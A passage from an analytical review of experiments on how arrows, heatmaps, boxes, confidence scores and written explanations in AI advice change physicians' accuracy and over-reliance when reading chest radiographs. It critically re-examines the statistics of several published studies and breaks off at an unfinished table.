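Even which group gained more depends on whether the gain is measured in percentage points or in odds. If internal and emergency medicine physicians started at 80% and radiologists at 90%, which are invented but plausible figures, the physicians' gain of 5.66 points would multiply their odds by 1.49, and the radiologists' gain of 3.41 points would multiply theirs by 1.57. The radiologists would have gained slightly more in odds, because the same gain in points raises the odds by a larger factor when fewer errors remain.

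Gaube and colleagues offer two explanations for the radiologists' smaller gain. The radiologists may already have been too accurate for arrows to make much difference, or the written findings may have been enough to direct them to the right area. Both explanations are reasonable, but the data don't establish that radiologists gained less. The researchers support the first explanation with the hardest of the six cases, on which arrows seemed to help even radiologists substantially. That is suggestive, but one case noticed after the fact is weak evidence. The experiment also had fewer participants than planned (117 internal and emergency medicine physicians and 106 radiologists, instead of 128 of each), which made a difference between the groups even harder to detect.

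This study is therefore not a good reason for a hospital to withhold marked advice from radiologists. The average gain across all participants was between four and five points, and this figure is better supported than the one for either group.

The experiment did not test how arrows affect physicians when the advice is wrong. Gaube and colleagues left out wrong advice because they wanted to test an ideal case and because, with only eight cases, an obvious error might have led physicians to dismiss the adviser. They suspect that their physicians would also have followed wrong advice, because physicians in the 2021 experiment often did and the two samples did not differ significantly in accuracy on correct advice without arrows (p = 0.09). But a p-value of 0.09 does not establish that the samples were alike. The physicians in 2021 also saw no arrows on the wrong advice, and an arrow might have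 exposed the error or hidden it.

### A heatmap beside the radiograph

Senoner's team asked radiologists in the United States whether each of 50 chest radiographs showed at least one lung lesion. The researchers randomly assigned 61 radiologists to see only an AI score and 52 to see the same score with a heatmap. The heatmap appeared on a separate copy to the right of the radiograph, so it never covered the image the radiologist was reading.

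This mark came from a real model, unlike Gaube's arrows. Senoner's team computed the heatmaps by applying Grad-CAM to a trained network from the CheXlocalize study, where Grad-CAM had an average hit rate of about 60%. On the eight images the network flagged, two other methods gave similar heatmaps, with average correlations to Grad-CAM's of 0.92 and 0.63. This agreement makes it less likely that the result depends on the choice of Grad-CAM, but all three methods could still highlight the wrong place.

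The score ran from 0 (almost certainly a lesion) to 100 (almost certainly no lesion). Under the instructions, any score below 90 indicated a suspected lesion, so radiologists had to remember that even an 85 was a warning. The heatmap may have helped partly by making the score easier to interpret. If so, it would add less to a system that simply displays "lesion suspected".

Radiologists with the heatmap had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, compared with 79.1% for those without it, a difference of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3, P = 0.010). The heatmap group happened to have more experience, 15.4 years against 11.9, but the effect remained significant when the researchers adjusted for that. The AI alone scored 82.2%, between the two groups.

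Radiologists who saw the heatmap and those who didn't both detected 90.4% of the lesions. The whole improvement in balanced accuracy must therefore be in specificity, which the published figures imply rose from about 68% to about 77% with the heatmap. Over the 43 healthy images, that means roughly ten false alarms per radiologist instead of fourteen. Senoner and colleagues suggest that detection didn't change because radiologists are cautious about missing a lesion whether or not they see a heatmap.

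In Senoner's study, the heatmap made radiologists less likely to call healthy lungs abnormal, which was their main error. They rarely overlooked lesions, the error a mark is usually meant to correct.

### Following right scores and overruling wrong ones

Senoner's team also separated the images by whether the AI was correct. Radiologists with the heatmap followed 82.1% of the AI's correct scores, compared with 72.4% for those without it (P = 0.001). Radiologists without the heatmap therefore overruled correct scores about 54% more often.

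The supplement shows which scores were right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion present (7 images) | 5 | 2 missed lesions |
| No lesion (43 images) | 40 | 3 false alarms |

Combining these counts with the published rates shows that nearly all of the improvement came from healthy images that the AI had correctly cleared. With the heatmap, the average radiologist followed 36.9 of the AI's 45 correct scores. Based on the detection rate, between 4.3 and 5 of those were on images with lesions, so about 32 were on the 40 healthy images. The same calculation without the heatmap gives about 28. Agreement with the AI on these healthy images therefore rose from around 70% to around 81%.

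Surprisingly, a heatmap helps most on images without a lesion. The radiologist may check the hottest area, see a harmless rib or vessel, and conclude that even the AI's best candidate isn't a lesion. Or the heatmap may make the AI's score seem more credible, so the radiologist stops questioning it. A radiologist who checks the area should also catch some of the AI's errors, while one who simply trusts the score more should miss more of them.

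Senoner and colleagues hypothesized that heatmaps would improve experts' performance by making them more likely to follow accurate predictions and to overrule wrong ones. Radiologists did follow accurate predictions more often with the heatmap, but they overruled only 50.8% of the wrong scores, compared with 57.7% without it.

The paper's main text reports no test of this difference, although it reports one for the radiologists' response to correct scores. It also reports tests of both effects in a parallel experiment, in which Siemens factory workers inspected circuit boards. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only an improvement. Such a test would have returned a high p-value for the radiologists' errors but couldn't have distinguished harm from no effect.

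Five wrong scores per radiologist gives 305 readings without the heatmap and 260 with it. If every reading were independent, the 95% interval for the effect of the heatmap would run from about 15 points less overruling to 1 point more. The readings aren't independent, because the same people looked at the same five images, and one unusual image could change the result considerably. The data suggest that the heatmap does harm but don't establish it. They don't support the prediction that heatmaps help radiologists catch errors.

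Senoner's main results combine the AI's missed lesions with its false alarms, but the detection rate sets some limits on each. Radiologists found an average of 6.3 of the 7 lesions. The AI had flagged only five, so they must have found at least 1.3 of the 2 it missed. With the heatmap, they overruled 2.5 wrong scores in total, of which at most 1.2 were false alarms. They therefore accepted at least 60% of the 3 false alarms. Without the heatmap, the same reasoning gives at least 48%.

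The simplest explanation for the identical detection rates is that the heatmap had no effect on any of the lesion images. If so, the whole drop in overruling came from the three false alarms, which radiologists rejected 11 or 12 points less often when they could see a heatmap. This fits the worry that a wrong label is more convincing when it comes with a plausible location, but the estimate depends on three images and an assumption about the other seven.

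With a heatmap, the factory workers overruled 96.9% of wrong scores, compared with 86.4% without one (P = 0.007), and they also followed more of the right scores, as the researchers had predicted. In the discussion, Senoner and colleagues write that domain experts with explainable AI were more likely to do both, which is true of the workers but not of the radiologists.

The difference between the two jobs probably matters, because knowing where to look is most useful when the reader can settle the question by looking there. A worker could compare a highlighted component with a picture of a faultless board, which was on the screen throughout. If the component matched the picture, the AI was wrong. A radiologist looking at a highlighted patch of lung has no picture of what this patient's lung should look like, and a rib crossing a vessel can resemble a nodule.

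Senoner's team used a similar argument about realism to distinguish their work from Gaube's, objecting that hand-made annotations can't show whether real explainable AI improves performance. This is a fair criticism of Gaube's arrow study, but Senoner's study tested only one heatmap method on one network, so it provides little evidence about a commercial detector with tidier marks. Senoner's team also cite an earlier study of clinicians by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which adding explanations to AI predictions raised accuracy by only 1.5 points. They suggest that participants in that study may have trusted the AI less because they also saw predictions from deliberately biased models.

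### Boxes on wrong results

Bernstein and colleagues focused their experiment on wrong AI advice and predicted that boxes would reduce the harm from both missed cancers and false alarms.

The comparison is between two of the four sessions. In both, radiologists believed that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file, but only one added a box to the "abnormal" results. Bernstein's supplement describes the boxes as nearly square, with a thin white border, and covering about a sixth to a quarter of one lung. The box surrounded the tumour in cancer cases, and in false alarms it surrounded crowded vessels or overlapping shadows that someone could plausibly mistake for a lesion.

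The table gives the share of readings that the radiologists got right:

| | Without box | With box | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, AI right (41 cases) | 95.1% | 97.8% | < 0.001 |
| Healthy, AI right (37 cases) | 89.7% | 90.7% | 0.97 |
| Cancer, AI wrong (4 cases) | 67.0% | 79.3% | 0.04 |
| Healthy, AI wrong (8 cases) | 14.0% | 19.5% | 0.19 |

Readers did at least as well with boxes in every row. On the eight false alarms, where the box marked harmless anatomy, they recommended a needless CT in 80.5% of readings with the box and 86.0% without it. If boxes made false alarms much more persuasive, the rate should have been higher with the box. However, the 95% interval for the 80.5% runs from 52.7% to 93.8%, so the box could have had a moderate effect in either direction. Bernstein and colleagues list as a key point that false positives decreased with the box, but a p-value of 0.19 is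 too weak to support that claim.

Most of the harm from wrong advice also remained when the AI showed a box. Both error rates stayed far above those without AI, which were 2.7% for the cancers and 51.4% for the false alarms. Hospitals therefore could not rely on boxes to protect radiologists from a bad system.

The improvement on cancers the AI missed is the study's most striking result and the hardest to explain, because those images had no boxes in either session. Bernstein and colleagues propose that boxes on the other images saved effort. A radiologist who doesn't have to search the whole lung on every abnormal case may have more attention left for the cases the AI classifies as clear. If so, the benefit should grow as readers tire during a session. Researchers could check this by comparing early and late cases.

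The boxes might also have taught readers to doubt the AI. A radiologist who sees a box around a few ordinary vessels learns that the AI makes basic mistakes, and may look harder the next time it labels a radiograph "normal". Without the box, the radiologist couldn't tell what had triggered the "abnormal" label.

Because the session with boxes always came last, the readers may instead have improved through practice or by remembering a suspicious spot from an earlier session. Practice is the simpler explanation for an improvement on images without boxes. Practice or memory could also explain the improvement on correctly flagged cancers, although a box around the tumour could more plausibly have helped there.

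The sample is also very small. Five radiologists each read four cancers, giving 20 readings per session, so the fall in misses from 33.0% to 20.7% amounts to two or three answers. The change in false alarms is about two answers out of 40. These percentages are estimates from a statistical model and may not match the raw counts exactly, but a simple paired test on two or three changed answers would be far from significant. The p-value of 0.04 therefore depends heavily on the model's assumptions.

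Bernstein's team chose the wrong-advice cases partly because the radiologists had read them relatively well without AI. Some of that success would have been luck, so performance on those cases would probably have slipped in later sessions whatever the AI did. Comparing those sessions with the one without AI therefore exaggerates the harm from wrong advice. The comparison between advice with and without a box isn't biased in this way, because both came after the session without AI.

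In Bernstein's study, as in Gaube's, marking the location had little effect on readers' confidence. On false alarms, confidence averaged 3.8 out of 5 with the box and 4.0 without, and on missed cancers it averaged 4.4 in both conditions. The study also found no effect of the box on confidence in correct results.

### Why the results on wrong advice differ

The heatmap group in Senoner's experiment overruled fewer AI errors, while Bernstein's readers overruled more in the session with boxes. The two findings may not conflict, because Senoner's difference could be due to chance and Bernstein's to practice.

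If both results are real, the type of mark could explain them. A box with a thin border marks one definite area, and a radiologist can look inside it and disagree with the AI. A Grad-CAM heatmap is vaguer. Its red patch may cover several structures, any of which could have led to the AI's score, and a reader who is inclined to believe the score can usually find something under the red that looks slightly abnormal. This would make heatmaps harder to refute than boxes, but neither experiment tested this because each used only one kind of mark.

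The mix of errors may matter too. In Bernstein's data, most of the apparent benefit was on cancers that the AI had missed. In Senoner's data, the loss was probably on false alarms, where Bernstein found only a small and uncertain change. A result that pools missed cancers and false alarms will depend on how many of each the researchers included.

So far, the evidence that marks increase over-reliance on AI advice in chest radiograph reading comes largely from Senoner's 6.9-point difference, which is not an established effect. The evidence that marks reduce over-reliance is no stronger, since it comes from five radiologists who always saw the boxes last. The evidence that marks help when the advice is correct is considerably better. Two larger randomised experiments and one small one all found an improvement, using different marks and tasks, though the size of the gain varied with the information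 already in the unmarked advice.

A better test of wrong advice would need about 800 readings with the mark and 800 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference in overruling, assuming independent readings. With as many radiologists as Senoner's team had, each would read around 15 images with wrong advice instead of five, and somewhat more to allow for readings that aren't independent. The researchers would also have to randomise who sees the mark and report missed lesions and false alarms separately.

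## A marked region compared with an example image

In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) also tested marked regions with both right and wrong advice, but compared them with an example image rather than with no mark. Some physicians saw a box on the patient's radiograph, while others saw a typical radiograph of the diagnosis the AI proposed. Physicians who saw boxes did clearly better than the others when the advice was right. They did slightly worse when it was wrong, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

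### Advice from "ChestAId"

Prinster's team recruited physicians in the United States between April and September 2022, through medical school mailing lists and emails to colleagues. They excluded 54 of the 274 participants for failing an attention check, which left 132 radiologists and 88 internal or emergency medicine physicians. The median time in practice was three years, and 166 of the 220 were residents. At most 88 of those residents were in internal or emergency medicine, so at least 78 were in radiology, and "radiologist" in this study often means a radiologist in training.

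Each physician read eight cases with advice from ChestAId, a fictional deep-learning tool that the study website described as performing about as well as experts. Each case went as follows:

1. The physician read a short clinical history and had to open the radiograph in a viewer, without any advice.
2. When the physician was ready, the website displayed the AI's findings, diagnosis, confidence and explanation next to the radiograph. The physician could return to the viewer at any time.
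3. The physician accepted the advice as it was, modified the pre-filled text, or rejected it and wrote a diagnosis from scratch.
4. The physician rated their own confidence and the usefulness of the advice.

This timing falls between concurrent and second-reader use. The physicians looked at the image before they saw the advice, but unlike half of the veterinary radiologists in Fogliato's study, they didn't have to commit to a provisional diagnosis first. Accepting the advice also took less work than rejecting it.

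For each physician, the researchers randomly chose six cases to have correct advice and two to have incorrect advice. They also gave each piece of advice a random confidence level, a whole number from 65% to 94%. These levels averaged about 80%, close to the 75% of cases in which the AI was right. But advice with 90% confidence was no more likely to be right than advice with 70%, so physicians couldn't have used the confidence level to catch errors.

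Each physician saw only one type of explanation. The published counts imply that 98 physicians saw boxes marking the regions that had supposedly informed the AI's diagnosis, and 122 saw example images. Each example image came with text saying that it was from the AI's training data and that the AI had found the patient's radiograph similar to it. Three radiologists produced both kinds of explanation by hand.

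### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

| | Example image | Box | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice | 617 of 723 correct (85.3%) | 541 of 583 correct (92.8%) | +7.5 points |
| Wrong advice | 62 of 238 correct (26.1%) | 45 of 191 correct (23.6%) | −2.5 points |

Prinster and colleagues analysed these answers with a logistic regression. When the advice was right, the coefficient (β) for boxes compared with example images was 0.86, so boxes multiplied the odds of a correct answer by e^0.86 = 2.36 (p < 0.001, adjusted for the number of tests). Physicians with example images gave 617 correct answers and 106 incorrect ones, which means odds of 5.8 and an error rate of about 15%. Multiplying those odds by 2.36 gives 13.7, which corresponds to an error rate of about 7% with boxes.

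The regression adjusts for several characteristics of the physicians and for how long they spent in the image viewer. The adjustment for time is questionable because the type of explanation might change how long a physician looks at the image. But the raw counts give an odds ratio of 2.21, so the result doesn't depend much on the adjustments.

For wrong advice, β was −0.23, an odds ratio of 0.79 (adjusted p = 0.39). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.47 to 1.34. If physicians are correct 26.1% of the time with an example image, the interval corresponds to an accuracy of 14% to 32% with a box, so boxes could have lowered accuracy considerably or raised it slightly.

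In the regression, the effect of boxes differed significantly between right and wrong advice (interaction β = 1.09, adjusted p = 0.01). The interaction's odds ratio, 2.97, is the odds ratio for right advice (2.36) divided by the one for wrong advice (0.79). The interaction alone doesn't show that boxes make wrong advice more dangerous, because it would be just as large if boxes tripled the odds of a correct answer when the advice was right and had no effect when it was wrong.

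The study was too small to settle whether boxes do harm when the advice is wrong. If boxes lowered accuracy with wrong advice by 7.5 points, as much as they raised it with right advice, the study had only about a 43% chance of detecting the drop with its 429 readings of wrong advice, even if every reading is treated as independent. It would have needed about 500 readings in each group for an 80% chance. Prinster and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too little data on wrong advice and recommend that future studies include more.

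The standard errors printed with these percentages are too small to reuse. For wrong advice, the paper gives 23.6% ± 1.02 and 26.1% ± 1.06, but the correct standard errors for 191 and 238 independent readings are about 3.1 and 2.8. The printed values match a calculation that uses all 1,735 readings in the study instead of the number in each group. With the printed values, many chance differences between individual cases would look highly significant.

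Accuracy with wrong advice is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance. Prinster's team counted an answer as correct only if the physician gave the right diagnosis, so a physician who rejected the AI's "pulmonary nodule" but missed the patient's rib fracture was marked wrong without having followed the AI. The 76% error rate with boxes is therefore an upper limit on how often physicians followed the wrong advice. In 2021, Gaube and colleagues used the same eight cases but counted any rejection of wrong advice as correct. Their radiologists overruled about 50% of the wrong advice and their other physicians about 38%, whereas Prinster's physicians gave the right diagnosis about 25% of the time. The scoring rule probably explains some of this gap, although the experiments also differed in other ways, such as when the advice appeared.

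Publicity about the study emphasized over-reliance more than the accuracy results justify. A press release from the journal's publisher, the Radiological Society of North America, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), begins by warning that physicians may rely too much on AI that points to a specific area. Its main text reports the accuracy figures of 23.6% and 26.1% without comment, and only a figure caption mentions that there was no evidence of a difference between them. The warning rests mainly on a separate measure of how quickly physicians agreed with the AI, which Prinster's team call "simple trust". The headline of AuntMinnie's trade news report, *Radiologists prefer local AI advice over global*, is also misleading, because the type of explanation had no significant effect on how useful physicians rated the advice.

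### Stated confidence and expertise

When the advice was right, the advantage of boxes over example images depended on both the AI's stated confidence and the physician's specialty. The table shows the odds ratio for boxes in each situation, with adjusted p-values:

| | Low stated confidence | High stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal and emergency medicine physicians | 1.07 (p = 0.84) | 5.05 (p = 0.002) |
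| Radiologists | 3.06 (p = 0.03) | 1.75 (p = 0.28) |

As the stated confidence rose, the odds ratio increased by a factor of 4.7 for internal and emergency medicine physicians and fell to 0.57 times its earlier value for radiologists. The three-way interaction, which tests whether these two changes differ, was significant (β = −1.05, adjusted p = 0.04).

That coefficient corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.35, but dividing 0.57 by 4.7 gives 0.12, which is 0.35 squared. The two figures probably differ because the regression treats confidence as a continuous scale and reports the interaction per standard deviation, while the table compares points two standard deviations apart. If so, "low" and "high" mean confidence levels of roughly 71% and 88%.

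Prinster and colleagues conclude that boxes were more effective for non-radiologists only when the AI's confidence was high, and for radiologists only when it was low. The claim about non-radiologists is fairly well supported, since their odds ratios of 1.07 and 5.05 are far apart. The claim about radiologists is much weaker, because their odds ratio at high confidence has a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.8, which includes the 3.06 at low confidence. Boxes may well have helped radiologists about equally at both levels.

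The researchers suggest that boxes shown with high confidence were especially persuasive to non-radiologists, while radiologists were especially sceptical of example images shown with low confidence. However, the explanations themselves also varied with the confidence level. At 80% or higher, the boxes fitted the abnormality more closely than at lower levels, and the example images were classic cases of the diagnosis rather than subtler ones. The researchers wanted to imitate a realistic system, whose explanations might well be worse when its confidence is low, but this makes it impossible to tell whether physicians were responding to the confidence level or to the explanations themselves.

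The pictures alone could explain the results, since each odds ratio compares a box with an example image and a change in either could affect it. A tight box shows an emergency physician exactly where to look, while a loose one leaves them to pick out the pneumonia from the ribs and vessels around it. A radiologist can probably do this easily, so a loose box would still be useful to them. A subtle example image might also give a radiologist little reason to accept the diagnosis, which would make boxes look better by comparison.

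Researchers could separate these explanations by giving some physicians tight boxes with 70% confidence and loose boxes with 90%. The existing data might also help, because the pictures changed abruptly at 80% while the confidence number changed gradually. If accuracy jumped between 79% and 80%, the pictures would be the likely cause. But there are only about 44 readings with correct advice at each confidence level, divided among both types of explanation and both groups of physicians, so only a very large jump would be detectable.

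### Differences between the eight cases

The overall averages conceal a lot of variation. In this table, each pair of percentages gives accuracy with the example image and then with the box:

| Correct diagnosis | Right advice: example, box | Wrong diagnosis proposed | Wrong advice: example, box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90%, 94% | Lingular pneumonia | 39%, 21% |
| Right sternoclavicular dislocation | 94%, 100% | Right pleural plaque | 30%, 13% |
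| Hiatus hernia | 80%, 97% | Normal | 20%, 22% |
| Right pneumothorax | 97%, 97% | Right lower lobe pneumonia | 26%, 27% |
| Right upper lobe pneumonia | 96%, 94% | Pulmonary venous congestion | 58%, 48% |
| Rib fracture | 46%, 64% | Pulmonary nodule | 6.5%, 22% |
| Pulmonary oedema | 90%, 99% | Left lower lobe pneumonia | 20%, 17% |
| Left pneumothorax | 90%, 96% | Left lower lobe pneumonia | 18%, 21% |

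When the advice was right, boxes gave the largest advantage on the rib fracture (18 points) and the hiatus hernia (17 points), where part of the stomach has pushed up into the chest. Both are easy to miss. The hernia lies behind the heart, and Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians in their experiment may have mistaken overlapping ribs in the fracture case for a nodule. They note that adjusting the contrast and magnifying the image should have revealed both. A box gives physicians a reason to do this in the right place.

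Without these two hard cases, the advantage of boxes falls from 7.5 percentage points to 3.7, but the odds ratio stays at about 2.2, so the benefit isn't due to the hard cases alone. The difference in points shrinks because physicians with example images were already right 93% of the time on the other six cases, which left little room for boxes to improve accuracy.

Boxes also seem to have helped more when the diagnosis didn't already give the location. Their average advantage was 2.5 points for the four diagnoses that name a side or a lobe, and 12 points for the other four. A physician given the diagnosis "right upper lobe pneumonia" already knows where to look, and boxes added nothing in that case. With "rib fracture", the physician has 24 ribs to check, and seeing another patient's fracture doesn't narrow them down. I would expect this pattern if a box mainly helps by directing the reader's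 attention, but eight cases are too few to establish it, and the two hardest cases are both among the four that don't name a side or a lobe.

The results for wrong advice are less consistent. On the normal radiograph, the AI suggested pneumonia in the lingula, the part of the left lung next to the heart. Six of the 28 physicians shown a box gave the correct answer, compared with 11 of the 28 shown an example image. This is the largest apparent harm from boxes in the study, but the difference is only five answers, and the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 41 percentage points lower with the box to 6 points higher.

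Boxes had the opposite effect in the rib fracture case, where the AI wrongly called the fracture a pulmonary nodule. Six of 27 physicians with a box found the fracture, compared with two of 31 with an example image. If the box was on or near the broken rib, the AI had the right location but the wrong diagnosis, and a physician who looked closely could have corrected the diagnosis. The normal radiograph had no abnormality for the box to reveal.

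The study can't confirm the apparent pattern that boxes are harmful when they mark healthy tissue and helpful when they mark a real abnormality with the wrong name. Boxes did better than example images in four of the eight wrong-advice cases and worse in the other four, and a rough test suggests that chance alone could easily produce this much variation (p ≈ 0.3).

Prinster's team also kept the normal radiograph, which Gaube and colleagues left out in 2023 because it had nothing to mark. The results don't depend on this choice. Without the cases in which the AI's advice was "normal", boxes lead by 8.0 points when the advice is right and trail by 3.0 when it is wrong.

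### No group without an explanation

Every physician in Prinster's study saw either a box or an example image, so the 7.5-point difference could mean that boxes help, that example images hurt, or both. Any mismatch between the patient's radiograph and the example may have been more off-putting because physicians read that the AI considered the two images similar. By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* included a group of radiologists who saw only the AI's score, so its 4.7-point difference can be attributed to the heatmap.

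The 2023 experiment by Gaube and colleagues gives a rough idea of how the 7.5 points might divide. Arrows there raised accuracy by 3.41 points among radiologists and 5.66 points among other physicians, an average of 4.3 points when weighted by Prinster's mix of specialties. If boxes raised accuracy as much as arrows, they would account for about 4.3 of the 7.5 points, and the remaining 3 or so would be a loss from example images. This is only a guess, since the two experiments had different participants and scoring rules.

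The same problem affects the result for wrong advice. Compared with a plain label, boxes and example images could both have made physicians more likely to follow the AI, or both could have helped them catch its errors. The small difference between the two therefore doesn't mean that boxes are safe.

The study also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much wrong advice raised the error rate. Even with the right diagnosis and an example image, 54% of physicians got the rib fracture wrong, so many of those who missed it with wrong advice would presumably have missed it alone. Prinster's physicians all viewed the radiograph before seeing the advice, so the researchers could have asked for a provisional diagnosis then. This would have provided an unaided answer for every reading, but Fogliato's results suggest it would also have made physicians less likely to change their minds.

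### The same cases in three experiments

Prinster and colleagues present their results as an extension of Gaube's finding that marks help when the advice is right. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it would be if they had used different radiographs, because the eight cases from Gaube's 2021 experiment appear again in both the 2023 and 2024 experiments. Each experiment recruited new physicians, but if the rib fracture or the hiatus hernia happens to be unusually well suited to marks, it will skew the results in favour of marks each time.

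Radiographs can differ from one another more than physicians do. In the 2023 regression by Gaube and colleagues, the variance was 1.10 between cases and 0.60 between physicians. Recruiting more physicians makes the results for the study's eight cases more precise, but it does little to show how marks would work on other radiographs.

We can allow for this in Prinster's data by treating each case as a single observation. When the advice is right, boxes have an average advantage of 7.2 points over example images across the eight cases, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 13. The benefit therefore probably extends to similar radiographs, but its size is quite uncertain. When the advice is wrong, boxes do worse by an average of 3.4 points, with an interval from 13 points worse to 6 points better.

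## Boxes, heatmaps, confidence scores and written reasons

Prinster and colleagues compared a box with another patient's radiograph. Companies that sell AI for chest radiographs usually face narrower choices, about whether to outline a finding or colour it in and whether to add a confidence score or written reasons. Experiments on these choices have found differences of several percentage points, but many changed two things at once, so it is hard to tell which change mattered.

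### Outline, heatmap or both

Hong and colleagues asked five trainee radiologists to read 249 chest radiographs from emergency patients with acute respiratory symptoms. The same commercial detector analysed every image, and only the display of its results changed. Each trainee saw each radiograph once with an outline, once with a heatmap and once with both, at least a month apart and in random order. This kept practice from favouring one display, which was possible in Bernstein's study.

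| | Outline | Heatmap | Both | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 68.2% | 70.3% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| Specificity | about 89% | about 89% | about 89% | 70.1% |
| Share of all abnormalities found | 63.9% | 66.8% | 67.5% | 81.4% |

The trainees got credit for an abnormal radiograph only if they correctly identified at least one of its key abnormalities, a stricter rule than Bernstein's yes or no. With both the heatmap and the outline, their sensitivity was 3.3 percentage points higher than with the outline alone (p = 0.007), or about five more of the 162 abnormal radiographs per trainee. With the heatmap alone, it was 2.1 points higher than with the outline, which could easily be chance (p = 0.129). Trainees also found more of the individual abnormalities with the heatmap than with the outline (p = 0.043). Of these differences, only the advantage of showing both marks would remain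 significant after correction for comparing three displays.

It is tempting to conclude that colouring in a finding works better than outlining it. However, the two displays differed in how they showed confidence as well as in how they marked the location:

| | Confidence as a number | Confidence as a colour |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | Hong's outline display | no data |
| Coloured patch | no data | Hong's heatmap display |

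The patch may have been harder to overlook, which is the explanation Hong and colleagues favour, or the trainees may have grasped a colour faster than a number. Testing the two combinations missing from the table (a coloured outline, and a plain patch with a number beside it) would separate these explanations. Hong and colleagues also worry that readers will ignore blue patches, which have low scores but can still mark real abnormalities.

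Hong's study also provides evidence about wrong advice, because it used a real detector that made mistakes. Of the 87 radiographs without a significant abnormality, the detector flagged 26 and each trainee flagged only nine or ten. Even if the detector had also flagged all of those nine or ten, each trainee must have overruled at least 16 of its 26 false alarms. Bernstein's radiologists overruled only about a fifth of the false alarms they were given. One likely reason for the difference is that some of the detector's false alarms came with a low score, which made them easy to dismiss, while Bernstein's sham AI gave no score.

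Specificity differed by at most 0.4 points between the three displays, or about a third of a radiograph per trainee. In Hong's study, the heatmap made false alarms no more persuasive than the outline did. This is some evidence against the idea that heatmaps are harder to refute than boxes, although Hong's heatmaps coloured in a detector's findings and were probably tidier than Grad-CAM's. The study had no session with unmarked advice, so it can't show whether either mark was better or worse than a plain label.

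The trainees' larger problem was relying too little on the detector. Even with both marks on the screen, each missed roughly 20 abnormal radiographs that the detector had correctly flagged. Changing the display reduced these misses by only about five.

### A confidence score beside the label

Tang, Lai and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Artificial Intelligence User Interfaces*, built up the display one element at a time. Ten radiologists, two of them trainees, looked for lung nodules and masses on 140 chest radiographs, with no AI or with one of three versions of a commercial system's output:

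- text naming the finding
- the text and a confidence score
- the text, the score and an overlay marking the location on the image

According to Tang and colleagues' published abstract, 81 of the radiographs showed a nodule confirmed by a tissue sample, and 59 were normal on CT. A page on the vendor's website about Tang's 2023 conference poster reverses these totals. The abstract is more likely to be right because it gives the method of confirmation for each group.

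Tang's team measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how well the radiologists ranked images with nodules above normal ones. The intervals below are rough estimates based on the published p-values.

| | Area under the curve | Change from no AI | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.82 | | |
| Text | 0.87 | +0.05 (P < .001) | +0.02 to +0.08 |
| Text and score | 0.77 | −0.05 (P = .46) | −0.18 to +0.08 |
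| Text, score and overlay | 0.80 | −0.02 (P = .66) | −0.11 to +0.07 |

Only the plain text significantly improved on no AI, but the intervals for the other two displays are so wide that either could have helped as much as the text did. Oddly, a change of 0.05 is highly significant for plain text and far from significant for text and score. The estimate for text and score must be more than four times as uncertain, perhaps because the score helped some radiologists and confused others.

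*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) cites Tang's experiment as finding that localisation maps don't improve performance. But the full display differs from the plain text in both the score and the overlay. Only the overlay changes between the last two rows, so comparing them is the fair test of its effect, and the area under the curve rises from 0.77 to 0.80. If anything in the full display did harm, it was more likely the score, which coincided with a drop from 0.87 to 0.77. Both differences could be due to chance.

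A score might hurt in a few ways. The radiologists had only 25 seconds per case, so anything extra on the screen took time away from the radiograph. A radiologist who sees "nodule, 40%" also has to decide whether 40% is high for this system, and may dismiss a real nodule they would have looked for if the label had said only "nodule". Prinster's results also suggest that the benefit of a mark can depend on the stated confidence, at least for physicians who aren't radiologists.

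Tang's team displayed the score and the overlay only when the AI reported a finding, so the three versions were identical on every radiograph the AI marked as clear. Any real difference between the versions must come either from the flagged radiographs or from a change in how the radiologists treated the AI in general. Reporting results separately for flagged and clear radiographs would show which.

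### Written reasons and heatmaps

The text in Tang's displays named a finding but gave no reasons for it. Kayser's team tested written reasons, such as a sentence describing a hazy area at the base of one lung that could be pneumonia. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania, who had some training in reading chest radiographs but were not specialist radiologists. Each read 80 radiographs, 20 with each of four displays: the AI's finding alone, with a heatmap, with written reasons, and with both.

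The explanations came from a real model. It had learned to write reasons from sentences in radiologists' reports, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. The model picked a finding before writing a reason for it, so even a wrong finding came with a fluent reason. Participants read that each display came from a different AI, although all four used the same classifier.

The AI always proposed a finding, such as "pneumonia", and participants said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or not present. All of the AI's errors were therefore false alarms, and the experiment did not test what happens when the AI misses a finding. Three radiologists had judged whether each proposal was right, and the researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the proposals were right. The other 30% gave about 510 readings of wrong advice for each display, far more than in any experiment described so far.

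When the AI was wrong, participants who saw written reasons alone were correct less often than those who saw a heatmap, by 6.2 points, or both, by 7.3 points (p < 0.05 for each). Adding a heatmap therefore removed the disadvantage of written reasons, but the combination was only about one point better than a heatmap alone. When right and wrong advice were combined, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four displays. Participants agreed with the AI more often when they saw written reasons alone (67.3%) than when they saw the other displays (63.8% on average).

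Kayser and colleagues describe this as severe over-reliance caused by text, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The p-values are not corrected for the number of tests, and the researchers acknowledge that some of their effects lose significance after a correction. The 6.2 and 7.3 point differences are also between text and displays that include a heatmap. Showing that written reasons cause over-reliance requires comparing them with the AI's finding alone. The significant result reported for that comparison covers only the cases where the AI's advice was wrong but its explanation was otherwise accurate. In those cases, written reasons made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree with the advice (p < 0.05).

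That subset needs some explaining, because it may seem impossible to explain a wrong diagnosis accurately. The AI might say "alveolar haemorrhage" (bleeding into the air sacs) and support it by describing a pale area that really is on the radiograph but has another cause. Everything in the explanation is true except what it implies. The three radiologists rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it gave, and the researchers split the ratings into a better and a worse half. This gives four situations:

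| | Worse explanation | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|
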